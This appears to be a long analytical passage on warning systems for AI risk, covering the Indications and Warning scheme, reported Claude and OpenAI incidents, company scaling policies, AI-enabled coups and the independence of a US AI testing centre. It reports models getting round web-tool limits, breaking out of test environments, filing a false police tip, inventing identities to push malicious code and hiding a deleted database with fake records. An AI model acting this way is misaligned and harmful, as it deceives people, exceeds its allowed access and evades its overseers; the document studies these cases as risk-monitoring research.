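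The last row shows that the design can fail if investigators rely on the same news as the expert raters, because they will tend to confirm the raters' mistakes. The result is worse than acting on the middle alarm without investigating. Investigators need independent evidence, such as court records, budgets or interviews inside the country.

Investigation also adds to the detection delay, so an operator should skip it when soldiers are on their way to parliament. In slower cases, the operator can take steps that are easy to undo while investigating, such as sending observers or preparing a legal challenge.

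Low-level alarms needn't go beyond the investigators, which spares the public the kind of constant alerts that weakened people's response in Ukraine. But keeping the alarms secret permanently would be a mistake. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness by agencies can reduce scepticism and strengthen trust in their warnings. An operator could publish a yearly list of every investigation, with the probability at the start and what the investigators found.

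## Warning indicators now used for AI risk

Graded alarms already exist for AI. Most track what AI models do or could do, and few track the institutions meant to keep the models and their owners in check.

### The Indications and Warning scheme

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, borrows a method that American intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. It defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what it does. An indicator is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. The indicators came from four closed-door discussions in 2025 with AI companies,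 safety researchers and policy experts, along with interviews and two crisis simulations.

| Indicator | What an observer looks for |
|---|---|
| Scheming | A model secretly pursuing other goals while seeming to cooperate, for example with missing or invented records of its reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems to gain access or escape controls |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs, for example by answering differently in tests and in real use |
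| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement, including by hiding errors |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining data, permissions, network access or human help beyond set limits |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in training but not in new situations |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual loss of truthfulness or of compliance with safety rules as a model stays in use |

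Evidence about these indicators determines a warning level. "Production" here means real use as opposed to testing.

| Level | Conditions, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in one system; or signs becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
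| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale; or a system pursuing misaligned goals on its own, with effects spreading through critical infrastructure |

The scheme doesn't assign an action to any level, and its creators have left those measures for later publications. One of them says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* that the levels should help policymakers recognise when to pause, take stock and intervene. The scheme also gives no base rate or false-alarm rate, and its creators haven't tested the levels on past cases.

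It does contain one probability, where Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. By the cost-loss rule, that is right for anyone who thinks the harm would be at least twenty times the cost of prioritising it. But the 5% isn't linked to the levels, so a reader can't tell whether Level 3 means a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

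The levels also have no time window, so the level can rise but never fall unless old incidents expire. The paper reports that all seven indicators had already appeared across experiments, research and production, so Levels 0 and 1 were ruled out when the scheme was published.

### Trying the scheme on real incidents

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes its Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories, which could match the indicators as follows.

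| What Claude did | Possible indicator | What an evaluator could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Unauthorised resource acquisition | Little |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Deception, if the content was false | Whether one false statement is "systematic" |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or fee | Unauthorised resource acquisition | Little |
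| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool | Unauthorised resource acquisition or scheming | Whether the limit was a form of oversight |

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police tip line form to give a local police department false information about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the model's statement: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model had seen nobody, and a detective might have acted on the tip.

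The level depends on how the evaluator reads the definitions.

| Reading | Level |
|---|---|
| A company's own tests and internal use are not production | 1 |
| Acting on real websites counts as production, but the cases are sporadic | 2 |
| Categories that recur across testing and internal use are a consistent pattern | 3 |
| Any single Level 4 condition is enough, and a false police tip is measurable harm | 4 |

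Level 1 is hard to defend because internal use is neither research nor a controlled evaluation. Level 4 is hard to justify because Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact. Level 3 fits the wording slightly better than Level 2, because the cases came from both evaluations and internal use, and at least two of the four categories consist of getting around a restriction. Someone who considers a handful of cases among a vast number of Claude's actions "sporadic" could reasonably choose Level 2.

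The ratings given by the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank, don't settle how to read its scheme. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts three earlier groups of incidents at Level 2. In the first, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. In the second, Claude models entered the live systems of three organisations during security tests. In the third, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the human maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

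The analysts found unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation in that last case. Three indicators in one case is a Level 4 condition, while two, as in the Hugging Face case, is a Level 3 condition. The original table separates the Level 4 conditions with semicolons, and it isn't clear whether an incident has to meet all of them or only one. If one is enough, the scheme was already at Level 4 in February 2026. Its first documented example is a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025 and created over 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss, and the analysts link that pattern to three indicators as well. If an incident has to meet all the conditions, a single serious case could never raise the level to 4. The shorter definitions on the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* summary page omit the Level 3 condition about two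 indicators, so two evaluators could disagree just because they used different pages.

None of the responses depended on an indicator reaching a set level. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, and IANS reports that the White House directed AI firms to secure their systems.

### How many incidents there are depends on who looks

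The levels are based on incident counts that come mainly from the companies. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, involving six test runs. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that this search missed a group of transcripts that also had internet access. The company noticed the gap only while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and then found a fourth incident.

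It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This two-stage design suits rare events. The first search had missed one of the four incidents, which gives an actual miss rate of 25%. Such a figure is rare in this field, though an estimate from four cases is very rough. One weakness is that the Claude model doing the review might overlook the same things the acting model did.

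The published frequencies range from about 0.004% (six runs in 141,000) to 21%. The higher figure comes from the British tests, where Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The British testers had deliberately switched on internet access, whereas Anthropic's 141,000 runs were those in which it believed Claude could have obtained access. In both sets the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Neither figure is therefore a base rate for ordinary use, where Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely.

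More disclosure will also look like more misbehaviour. Anthropic says its October post is part of an effort to publish such reports more often. If it does, the number of known incidents will rise even if the models behave as before, just as better human rights monitoring made some countries' records appear to worsen.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies also have frameworks that set thresholds for what a model could do, whether or not it has done anything wrong. Anthropic published the first in 2023. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and notes that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

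Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. The first covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers help with new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The fourth, for automated research, is the most precise. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

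Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain in "effective" computing. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so the threshold would be reaching that in a single year.

Anthropic's own experts draft the risk assessment, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report omits important information.

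Crossing a threshold doesn't oblige the company to stop. Anthropic separates the measures it will take regardless of its rivals, such as logging all critical AI development and searching the logs for threats, from those it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay development only in narrow cases, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. GovAI thinks honesty about such limits is better than promises a company won't keep. That is fair, but without a required response, a threshold is mostly a sign that something has changed, and the company that crossed it decides what to do.

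#### Safety margins

Companies test models only at intervals, so a model could become dangerous between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin of six times effective computing power so that tests would detect the risk before a model reached that point. The margin covers less time as progress speeds up. It lasts about ten months at the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, and about five at the 81-fold rate that defines the threshold.

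Anthropic dropped the margin in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large it should be. It also admitted that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish the margin. It now relied instead on informal estimates of how a model might improve. Anthropic's reason is honest, but uncertainty about how large a margin should be is usually a reason to widen it.

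OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels for each dangerous ability. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needs them during development too. An internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early warning tests with alert thresholds that should be triggered before a model reaches those levels. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that its September 2025 update extended the framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

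None of the three companies' frameworks gives a base rate, a false-alarm rate or evidence that its thresholds are set correctly. Anthropic's doubling rule does include a number that later data could prove wrong. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) expresses risk in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", so nobody can calculate a Brier score from them.

#### How the thresholds have moved

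Anthropic records its changes publicly. The last column below is a rough judgement of each change's direction.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI research | Stricter |
| October 2024 | Replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates | Looser |
| October 2024 | Doubled the longest gap between full assessments to six months | Looser |
| February 2026 | Stopped promising to meet the full safety standard regardless of competitors | Looser |
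| April 2026 | Let the trust request outside review and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Ruled that the research threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing | Looser |

Under the July change, AI could be responsible for half of all progress without meeting the threshold. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI tools, and the tools doubled it again. The overall pace would be unchanged, so the threshold wouldn't be met. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is no sign of that. This definition is defensible, but it delays the warning, because AI's contribution can grow for some time before overall progress speeds up.

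Over 2026 the judgements about this one threshold went as follows.

| Date | Judgement |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic decides that Claude Opus 4.6 hasn't crossed the research threshold then in force, but calls ruling it out increasingly difficult and "more subjective than we would like" |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it may meet the threshold imminently |
| 5 November | METR judges it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed their early warning threshold |
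| 9 November | Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2 hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, on the basis of the models it expects to build |

Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that the last two judgements can both be right, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. According to the news briefing *Anthropic* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026), the investor filing of 2 November also says that the company had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But if the reviewers are right about the crossing, the alarm came almost four months late.

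By November, Anthropic was relying on its expectations as well as observed progress. That is sensible for a warning, since waiting for the data guarantees a delay. But outsiders can check the warning only if Anthropic gives a date by which progress should have doubled, and if it hasn't doubled by then, the warning was false.

### AI-enabled seizures of power

The schemes so far are about whether people will keep control of AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn of a different risk, that a few people will use AI to control everyone else. Anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, their refusal would no longer matter.

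The three name risk factors more than dated warning signs, but each factor suggests something to watch.

| Risk factor | What an observer could watch | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems loyal to an institution's leader | Whether rules for military and government AI require it to refuse unlawful orders | The rules may be secret |
| Hidden loyalties built into AI systems | Whether outsiders can audit how developers train them | A well-hidden loyalty leaves no sign |
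| A small group with exclusive access to powerful AI | How long developers use their strongest models before anyone else can | Companies choose what to disclose |

Anthropic's policy touches on two of these. Its industry-wide recommendations call for controls that stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules on using its models. Its own plan includes searching development logs for training that departs from the public document describing how Claude should behave. This is about as close as any existing scheme comes to checking for hidden loyalties. The company runs the check itself, so it would be better at catching a rogue employee than leaders acting together.

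One objection is that several companies build strong models, so no group will have a monopoly. This makes a takeover by one company harder, but it is less help against a government that can compel all the companies in its territory. Another objection is that AI could make coups harder, since a system trained to obey the law might refuse an order that a frightened soldier would carry out. Davidson and colleagues would probably accept this, as they want AI trained that way, but it depends on developers doing so. The most important objection for a warning system is that these signs are common. Nearly every large military is buying AI, and companies routinely test models internally before release. Treating either fact as an alarm would repeat the warning-signs fallacy.

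### A gradual loss of human influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could lose influence over society without anyone planning it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles, companies and states will have less reason to do what people want. When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it faster in others, for example if firms that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape the law.

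Kulveit and colleagues call for measures of how much influence people still have in each of these systems. The share of national income that goes to workers is an obvious measure for the economy. For the state, one could track how much tax revenue comes from wages or how many official decisions a person actually reviews.

Critics can reply that people don't hold power only through their labour. Pensioners vote and own property without working, and AI could give ordinary people better advocates than they have now. The nearest precedents are states that live on oil and need little from their citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that the state of institutions beforehand matters a great deal, which is a reason to measure them now. Norway's example doesn't refute the argument, because even an oil state needs people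 to run it.

A slow decline of this kind would look like the change of slope in the invented series at the start, with no single bad year. Labour's share of income also moves for many reasons besides AI. Neither this argument nor the one about coups includes a base rate, a false-alarm rate or a threshold. No AI-enabled coup or disempowerment has happened, so any base rate would have to come from looser comparisons, such as past coups.

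The Indications and Warning scheme would probably miss a gradual loss of human influence, even though Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as models accumulate influence over social and economic decisions. They also cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. All seven of their indicators describe the behaviour of models, so the level would not change if officials stopped checking what a well-behaved system recommended.

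### Trackers of AI governance

The OECD's monitor identifies AI incidents and hazards from news articles. One entry, *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), covers a June order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after someone found a way around their safeguards. The entry presents the event as a danger from AI. The monitor has no category for whether the government used its power over a company properly, which is the important question for someone watching institutions. The monitor's counts also depend on press coverage, and it has neither a base rate nor an alarm threshold.

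The AI Incident Database, which includes the case of the deleted company records, has the same limits. The AI Safety Index comes closer to rating institutions. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and uses a small panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices. Like V-Dem's ratings, these grades rely on expert judgment and can be skewed by a mood the experts share. They do not cover the public bodies that oversee the companies.

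Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It has since promised a yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures. Such a review can show whether a company kept its rules, but a company will still pass if it loosens a rule before doing something the old rule prohibited.

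Changes to the rules are therefore worth tracking separately. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five more between February and July 2026. An observer could code every change in all twelve companies' frameworks as stricter, looser or neutral, much as researchers code attempts to evade term limits. The observer could then count the changes at each company, including those that made none.

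## Calibrating institutional indicators for AI risk

Forecasters of political instability could test their models on more than a hundred past outbreaks. AI risk warning systems can't be tested this way because there have been no AI catastrophes, and the years without one are weaker evidence than they seem.

### What quiet years can rule out

If a catastrophe has the same chance *p* in every year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a run that quiet would have only a 5% chance. For large *n*, this comes to

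*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Ten quiet years are therefore consistent with a yearly risk anywhere from zero to roughly 30% (26% without the approximation). Showing by waiting alone that the risk is below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 quiet years.

The formula assumes that all ten years were equally dangerous, but the AI systems of 2016 couldn't have caused much harm on their own. If only the last three years count, the limit is 63%.

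Counting companies separately doesn't lower the upper limit on worldwide risk. Twelve developers over ten years make 120 quiet company-years, which gives an upper limit of 2.5% on the yearly risk for one company. For all twelve together, the limit is 26% again.

An indicator such as the dismissal of a regulator is useful only if it predicts that oversight is eroding, and if eroded oversight makes a catastrophe more likely. Designers can use the history of past democracies to test and calibrate how well the indicator predicts erosion. Nobody has data on whether erosion leads to an AI catastrophe, so designers have to state openly what they assume about that link.

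Whether to act on an alarm can depend on how much we assume that losing an institution raises the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that defending a testing agency costs $1 million and always works, and that a catastrophe would cost $1 billion. If losing the agency adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, the expected cost of losing it is $10 million. By the cost-loss rule, the defence is then worth funding once the agency has a 10% chance of being lost. If losing the agency adds only a tenth of a point, the expected cost is $1 million, and the defence never saves more than it costs. Two people who make different assumptions can therefore disagree about whether to act on an alarm even if they agree on everything it measures.

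### The procedure

1. Define the indicator so precisely that two strangers would record the same events.
2. Record changes to rules separately from changes in conduct.
3. Write down the thresholds before looking at the case.
4. Test the general form of the rule on past democracies, using scores as V-Dem first published them.
5. Borrow a base rate from those democracies and widen it.
6. Attach a response to each grade of alarm.
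7. Score the alarm on dates set in advance, then revise it.

The independence of a government AI testing body is a good example of an institutional indicator. The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models. It began under Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

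### Defining independence

"Independence" is too vague to record, so the indicator needs several observations that anyone could check. These definitions are illustrative.

| Observation | Counts as worse if |
|---|---|
| Leadership | Officials remove a head without giving a reason, or leave the post open for six months |
| Reporting line | Staff answer to a political office outside the parent department |
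| Publication | The body publishes no evaluation of a new model for three months |
| Resources | Budget or staff falls by a fifth in a year |
| Remit | A new rule gives its main work to another body |

Four of the five seem to have worsened in 2026. In April the centre's new director lost the job within days. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on The Washington Post, reports that the administration pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the centre has had only an acting director since.

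By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations, and it still hadn't resumed in November. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

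All of that is conduct, which a new commerce secretary could largely undo. The rules changed on 2 June, when Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary review of unreleased models. Lawfare points out that this puts the review in the security establishment rather than in the civilian office that had run the government's evaluations. Even this change is fairly easy to reverse, because it is only an executive order.

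There are innocent explanations too. Testing for hacking abilities involves classified information, which security agencies are used to handling. A White House official blamed the planned move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some people argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre is also still working. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a new test of chemistry risks that Scale AI produced with it. But a benchmark is a tool for testing models, so it doesn't replace the missing reports on how particular models performed.

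### Thresholds and responses

| Grade | Trigger within 12 months | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Log | One observation worsens through conduct | Record the date and source |
| Investigate | Two observations worsen, or one rule changes | An analyst looks for innocent explanations |
| Warn | Three worsen, including a rule change, and the investigation finds no good innocent explanation | Publish the findings and brief legislators |
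| Act | Evidence that officials altered or suppressed a finding | Go to court, or arrange testing by another body |

Under these rules, the alarm would have reached "Investigate" in June and become eligible for "Warn" in August. It would not have reached "Act", because nobody has shown that officials have altered the centre's findings, though critics fear they might.

This doesn't test the rules, since anyone who writes definitions after the events can easily make them fit. A fair test would apply the table unchanged to the British institute or to the American centre from 2027 onwards.

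The two departures may also share a cause, the turmoil around the administration's AI policy, so the table counts leadership departures only once, however many directors leave. Otherwise, an agency with one chronic problem could reach "Investigate" through resignations alone.

### Testing the rule on past democracies

In general form, the indicator is a watchdog losing its independence before the wider system erodes. A suitable stand-in is V-Dem's rating of whether bodies outside the legislature, such as auditors, prosecutors and ombudsmen, would investigate the executive. The test wouldn't be circular, because V-Dem's episode rule uses the EDI, which leaves this rating out. A rating of electoral commissions would be a worse choice because it feeds into the EDI.

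The warning has to use the scores available at the time, but the outcome should come from the latest release, which includes slow declines that V-Dem confirmed late.

Few cases remain after this. V-Dem has published complete yearly updates only since 2017, and the outcomes of the last three years are too recent to trust. That leaves seven years of data on about 75 democracies that weren't already in an episode, or about 525 country-years. At a rate of 2.7% a year, new episodes began in about 14 of them.

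Suppose that the rule catches 9 of those 14 and gives a false alarm in 5% of the quiet country-years.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 64% | 35% to 87% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 3% to 7% |
| Likelihood ratio | about 13 | about 5 to 29 |

The range for the likelihood ratio is slightly too wide because it combines the extremes of the other two ranges. The test would measure false alarms fairly well but misses badly. It is better to choose one or two versions of the rule beforehand than to try twenty and keep the best, because with 14 cases much of the best one's score would probably be luck.

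### Borrowing a base rate and widening it

The only measured base rate is the 2.7% for democracies, which may not apply to an agency with a $10 million budget. Nobody has counted how often young technical agencies lose their independence. This agency's risk could be lower than 2.7%, because most agencies attract no political attention. It could also be much higher, because the agency oversees an industry its government cares about, in a country V-Dem already classes as autocratizing. A range of 1% to 10% is therefore a guess.

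The table gives the probability of lasting erosion after the alarm goes off.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio 5 | Likelihood ratio 13 | Likelihood ratio 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 12% | 23% |
| 2.7% | 12% | 27% | 45% |
| 10% | 36% | 59% | 76% |

Even a range as wide as 5% to 76% is enough for some decisions. An investigation worth doing at a 2% chance is justified in every cell. A drastic step that needs a 50% chance is justified in only two, so it needs more evidence first. Most of that evidence would have to come from the investigation, because more years of democracy data wouldn't show whether an AI agency behaves like a country.

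### Scoring and revising

Nobody can score the alarm against catastrophes, but its operators can forecast smaller events and score those. The two readings of the American centre's move towards the White House lead to different expectations. If the move helps the centre, its budget should grow and its reports should reappear. If it muzzles the centre, the reports should stay unpublished or appear only when they flatter the companies. Three questions would start to separate these readings:

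- Will the centre have a permanent head on 30 June 2027?
- Will it publish an evaluation of an American company's new model by then?
- Will its next yearly budget exceed $10 million?

Judging a forecaster takes a fair number of such questions. Suppose that events a forecaster rates at 20% happen 40% of the time. Over 25 independent questions, about 10 events would happen instead of the expected 5, a gap of more than two standard deviations. Six or seven questions a quarter would add up to about 25 in a year, although questions about one agency are far from independent.

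Operators should revise warning rules on fixed dates, because an operator who adjusts a threshold just after an embarrassing alarm will tend to overcorrect. The old rule should keep running alongside the new one for a while so that people can compare them. The new rule's record should include only cases that arise after its adoption, even if it would have performed very well on the cases that inspired it.

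### Counting incidents against exposure

Suppose reported AI incidents rise from 10 to 30 in a year while the number of people using AI grows from 100 million to 400 million. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen by a quarter, from 0.10 to 0.075 incidents per million users. Epidemiologists call the number of people or hours at risk the exposure, and a count is hard to interpret without it.

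The drop is weak evidence that AI has become safer. With counts this small, chance alone means the underlying rate could have changed by anything from a fall of about 63% to a rise of about 53%. The answer also depends on which denominator the analyst uses. Apart from the numbers of users and incidents above, these figures are also invented.

| Exposure | Before | After | Change in incidents per unit |
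|---|---|---|---|
| People using AI | 100 million | 400 million | −25% |
| Hours of unsupervised work by AI agents | 50 million | 1 billion | −85% |
| Agents with access to live systems | 2 million | 5 million | +20% |

The most useful measure of exposure is the one closest to the harm. If most serious incidents involve agents with access to live systems, the incident rate per user would fall when millions of new users joined only to ask for recipes, even though nothing had improved.

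The share of incidents that gets reported also changes. If companies found 20% of their incidents in the earlier year and 40% in the later one, the true numbers were 50 and 75, and the rate per user fell by 62%, not 25%. A drop in the share of incidents that companies disclose would instead make the fall look larger than it was, and would be harder to notice.

Harm to society can grow while the incident rate falls, because thirty incidents do about three times as much damage as ten if they are equally severe. The rate is better for judging whether safety practices are working, and the count is better for deciding how many people should handle emergencies.

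Institutional indicators also need a measure of exposure, meaning how many times an institution could have acted. The American government restricted the release of models from two companies in June 2026, after a long period without such review. An observer who lists only the restricted models can't tell how often the government intervenes, so the list should include every major release since June.

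### Three events of 2026

The questions for judging a single event also work for AI governance, as three cases from 2026 show.

| Question | Export controls on Anthropic | Unpublished testing framework | Anthropic's looser promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or conduct? | Conduct, under existing powers | Conduct that hides a rule | Rules |
| Who can reverse it? | The Commerce Department | The administration or a judge | Anthropic |
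| Did the checks respond? | Neither Congress nor a court ended it | A lawsuit is under way | No outside body had to approve it |
| Did it happen again? | In a milder form, two weeks later | Yes, the refusal has continued since August | The policy has changed several more times |

#### The export controls

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users and restored them on 1 July, after the commerce secretary said he was satisfied with the company's security plans.

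Ten days before the ban, Trump's executive order said that nothing in its section on advanced models authorised mandatory licensing. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the ban was arbitrary and continued the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

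The ban could also have been a reasonable response to someone finding a way around the models' safeguards. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and strongly critical, says that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If a government abusing its power would impose such a ban twice as often as one with honest security concerns, the ban would raise the probability of abuse from 10% to only about 18%.

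On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model broadly only after the administration approved this in July. Because a rival got similar treatment, the feud is a less complete explanation and licensing a more likely one, although a request is milder than a ban. Conner thinks OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

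Licensing is not in itself institutional erosion. An article in Just Security, written before the ban, praised the June order for creating the framework for a mandatory review and criticised the government for leaving it voluntary. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe want governments to be able to stop a dangerous release, so an alarm triggered by every such intervention would be counterproductive. The alarm should instead track whether officials act under published rules that a court can review.

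The quick reversal is less reassuring because the same department imposed and lifted the ban, so the case gives no evidence that courts or Congress could have ended it.

#### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework for reviewing models around the start of August but still had not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Protect Democracy, the group behind the Threat Tracker, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce the key documents.

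Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, including the seven-page framework. For the framework, the government cited exemptions that cover classified information, material that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents.

Governments of all kinds keep security documents secret, and publishing a test of hacking abilities could help hackers, so secrecy about the benchmark is almost worthless as evidence of institutional erosion. But Protect Democracy had also asked for the legal authority behind the framework, the terms for companies joining a related scheme, and the names of the participating "trusted partners". Security alone is a less likely explanation for withholding all of these in full, so that deserves a higher likelihood ratio,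 though probably not a very high one.

The names matter because partners may see new models early. Conner imagines the president giving one party's national committee access before an election and denying it to the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but because the list is secret, outsiders can't rule it out.

An indicator also can't detect violations of an unpublished rule, because observers who haven't read the rule can't tell whether officials followed it. The indicator should therefore record the framework as "unknown" instead of "unchanged". A court order to publish the rule would help, as would the government complying with that order.

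#### Anthropic's looser promise

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to meet its full safety standard regardless of what competitors do. This is a rule change, and the people who could reverse it are the ones who made it, and they still face the same competition.

A company might make this change because commercial pressure has outweighed its caution, or because it realised it would break the old promise and preferred to admit it. The February text is equally likely under both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. An observer could instead check whether Anthropic releases a model that the old promise would have delayed, and whether other companies loosen their own policies within the year. If several do, shared pressure on the industry becomes a better explanation than one company's candour.

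### Base rates in a fast-moving field

Base rates help keep alarmed people from overestimating risk. Political scientists surveyed by Bright Line Watch expected about twice as many bad events as happened, and people who read about rogue AI agents every morning are probably tempted to make the same mistake.

Forecasters of AI progress have made the opposite mistake, underestimating change. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that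 AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. An AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem appeared in September 2026.

Todd attributes the early misses to what amounts to a structural break. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often landed halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible way to treat a break that might have been noise, but it produced bad forecasts, and Todd had corrected for it by the end of 2025.

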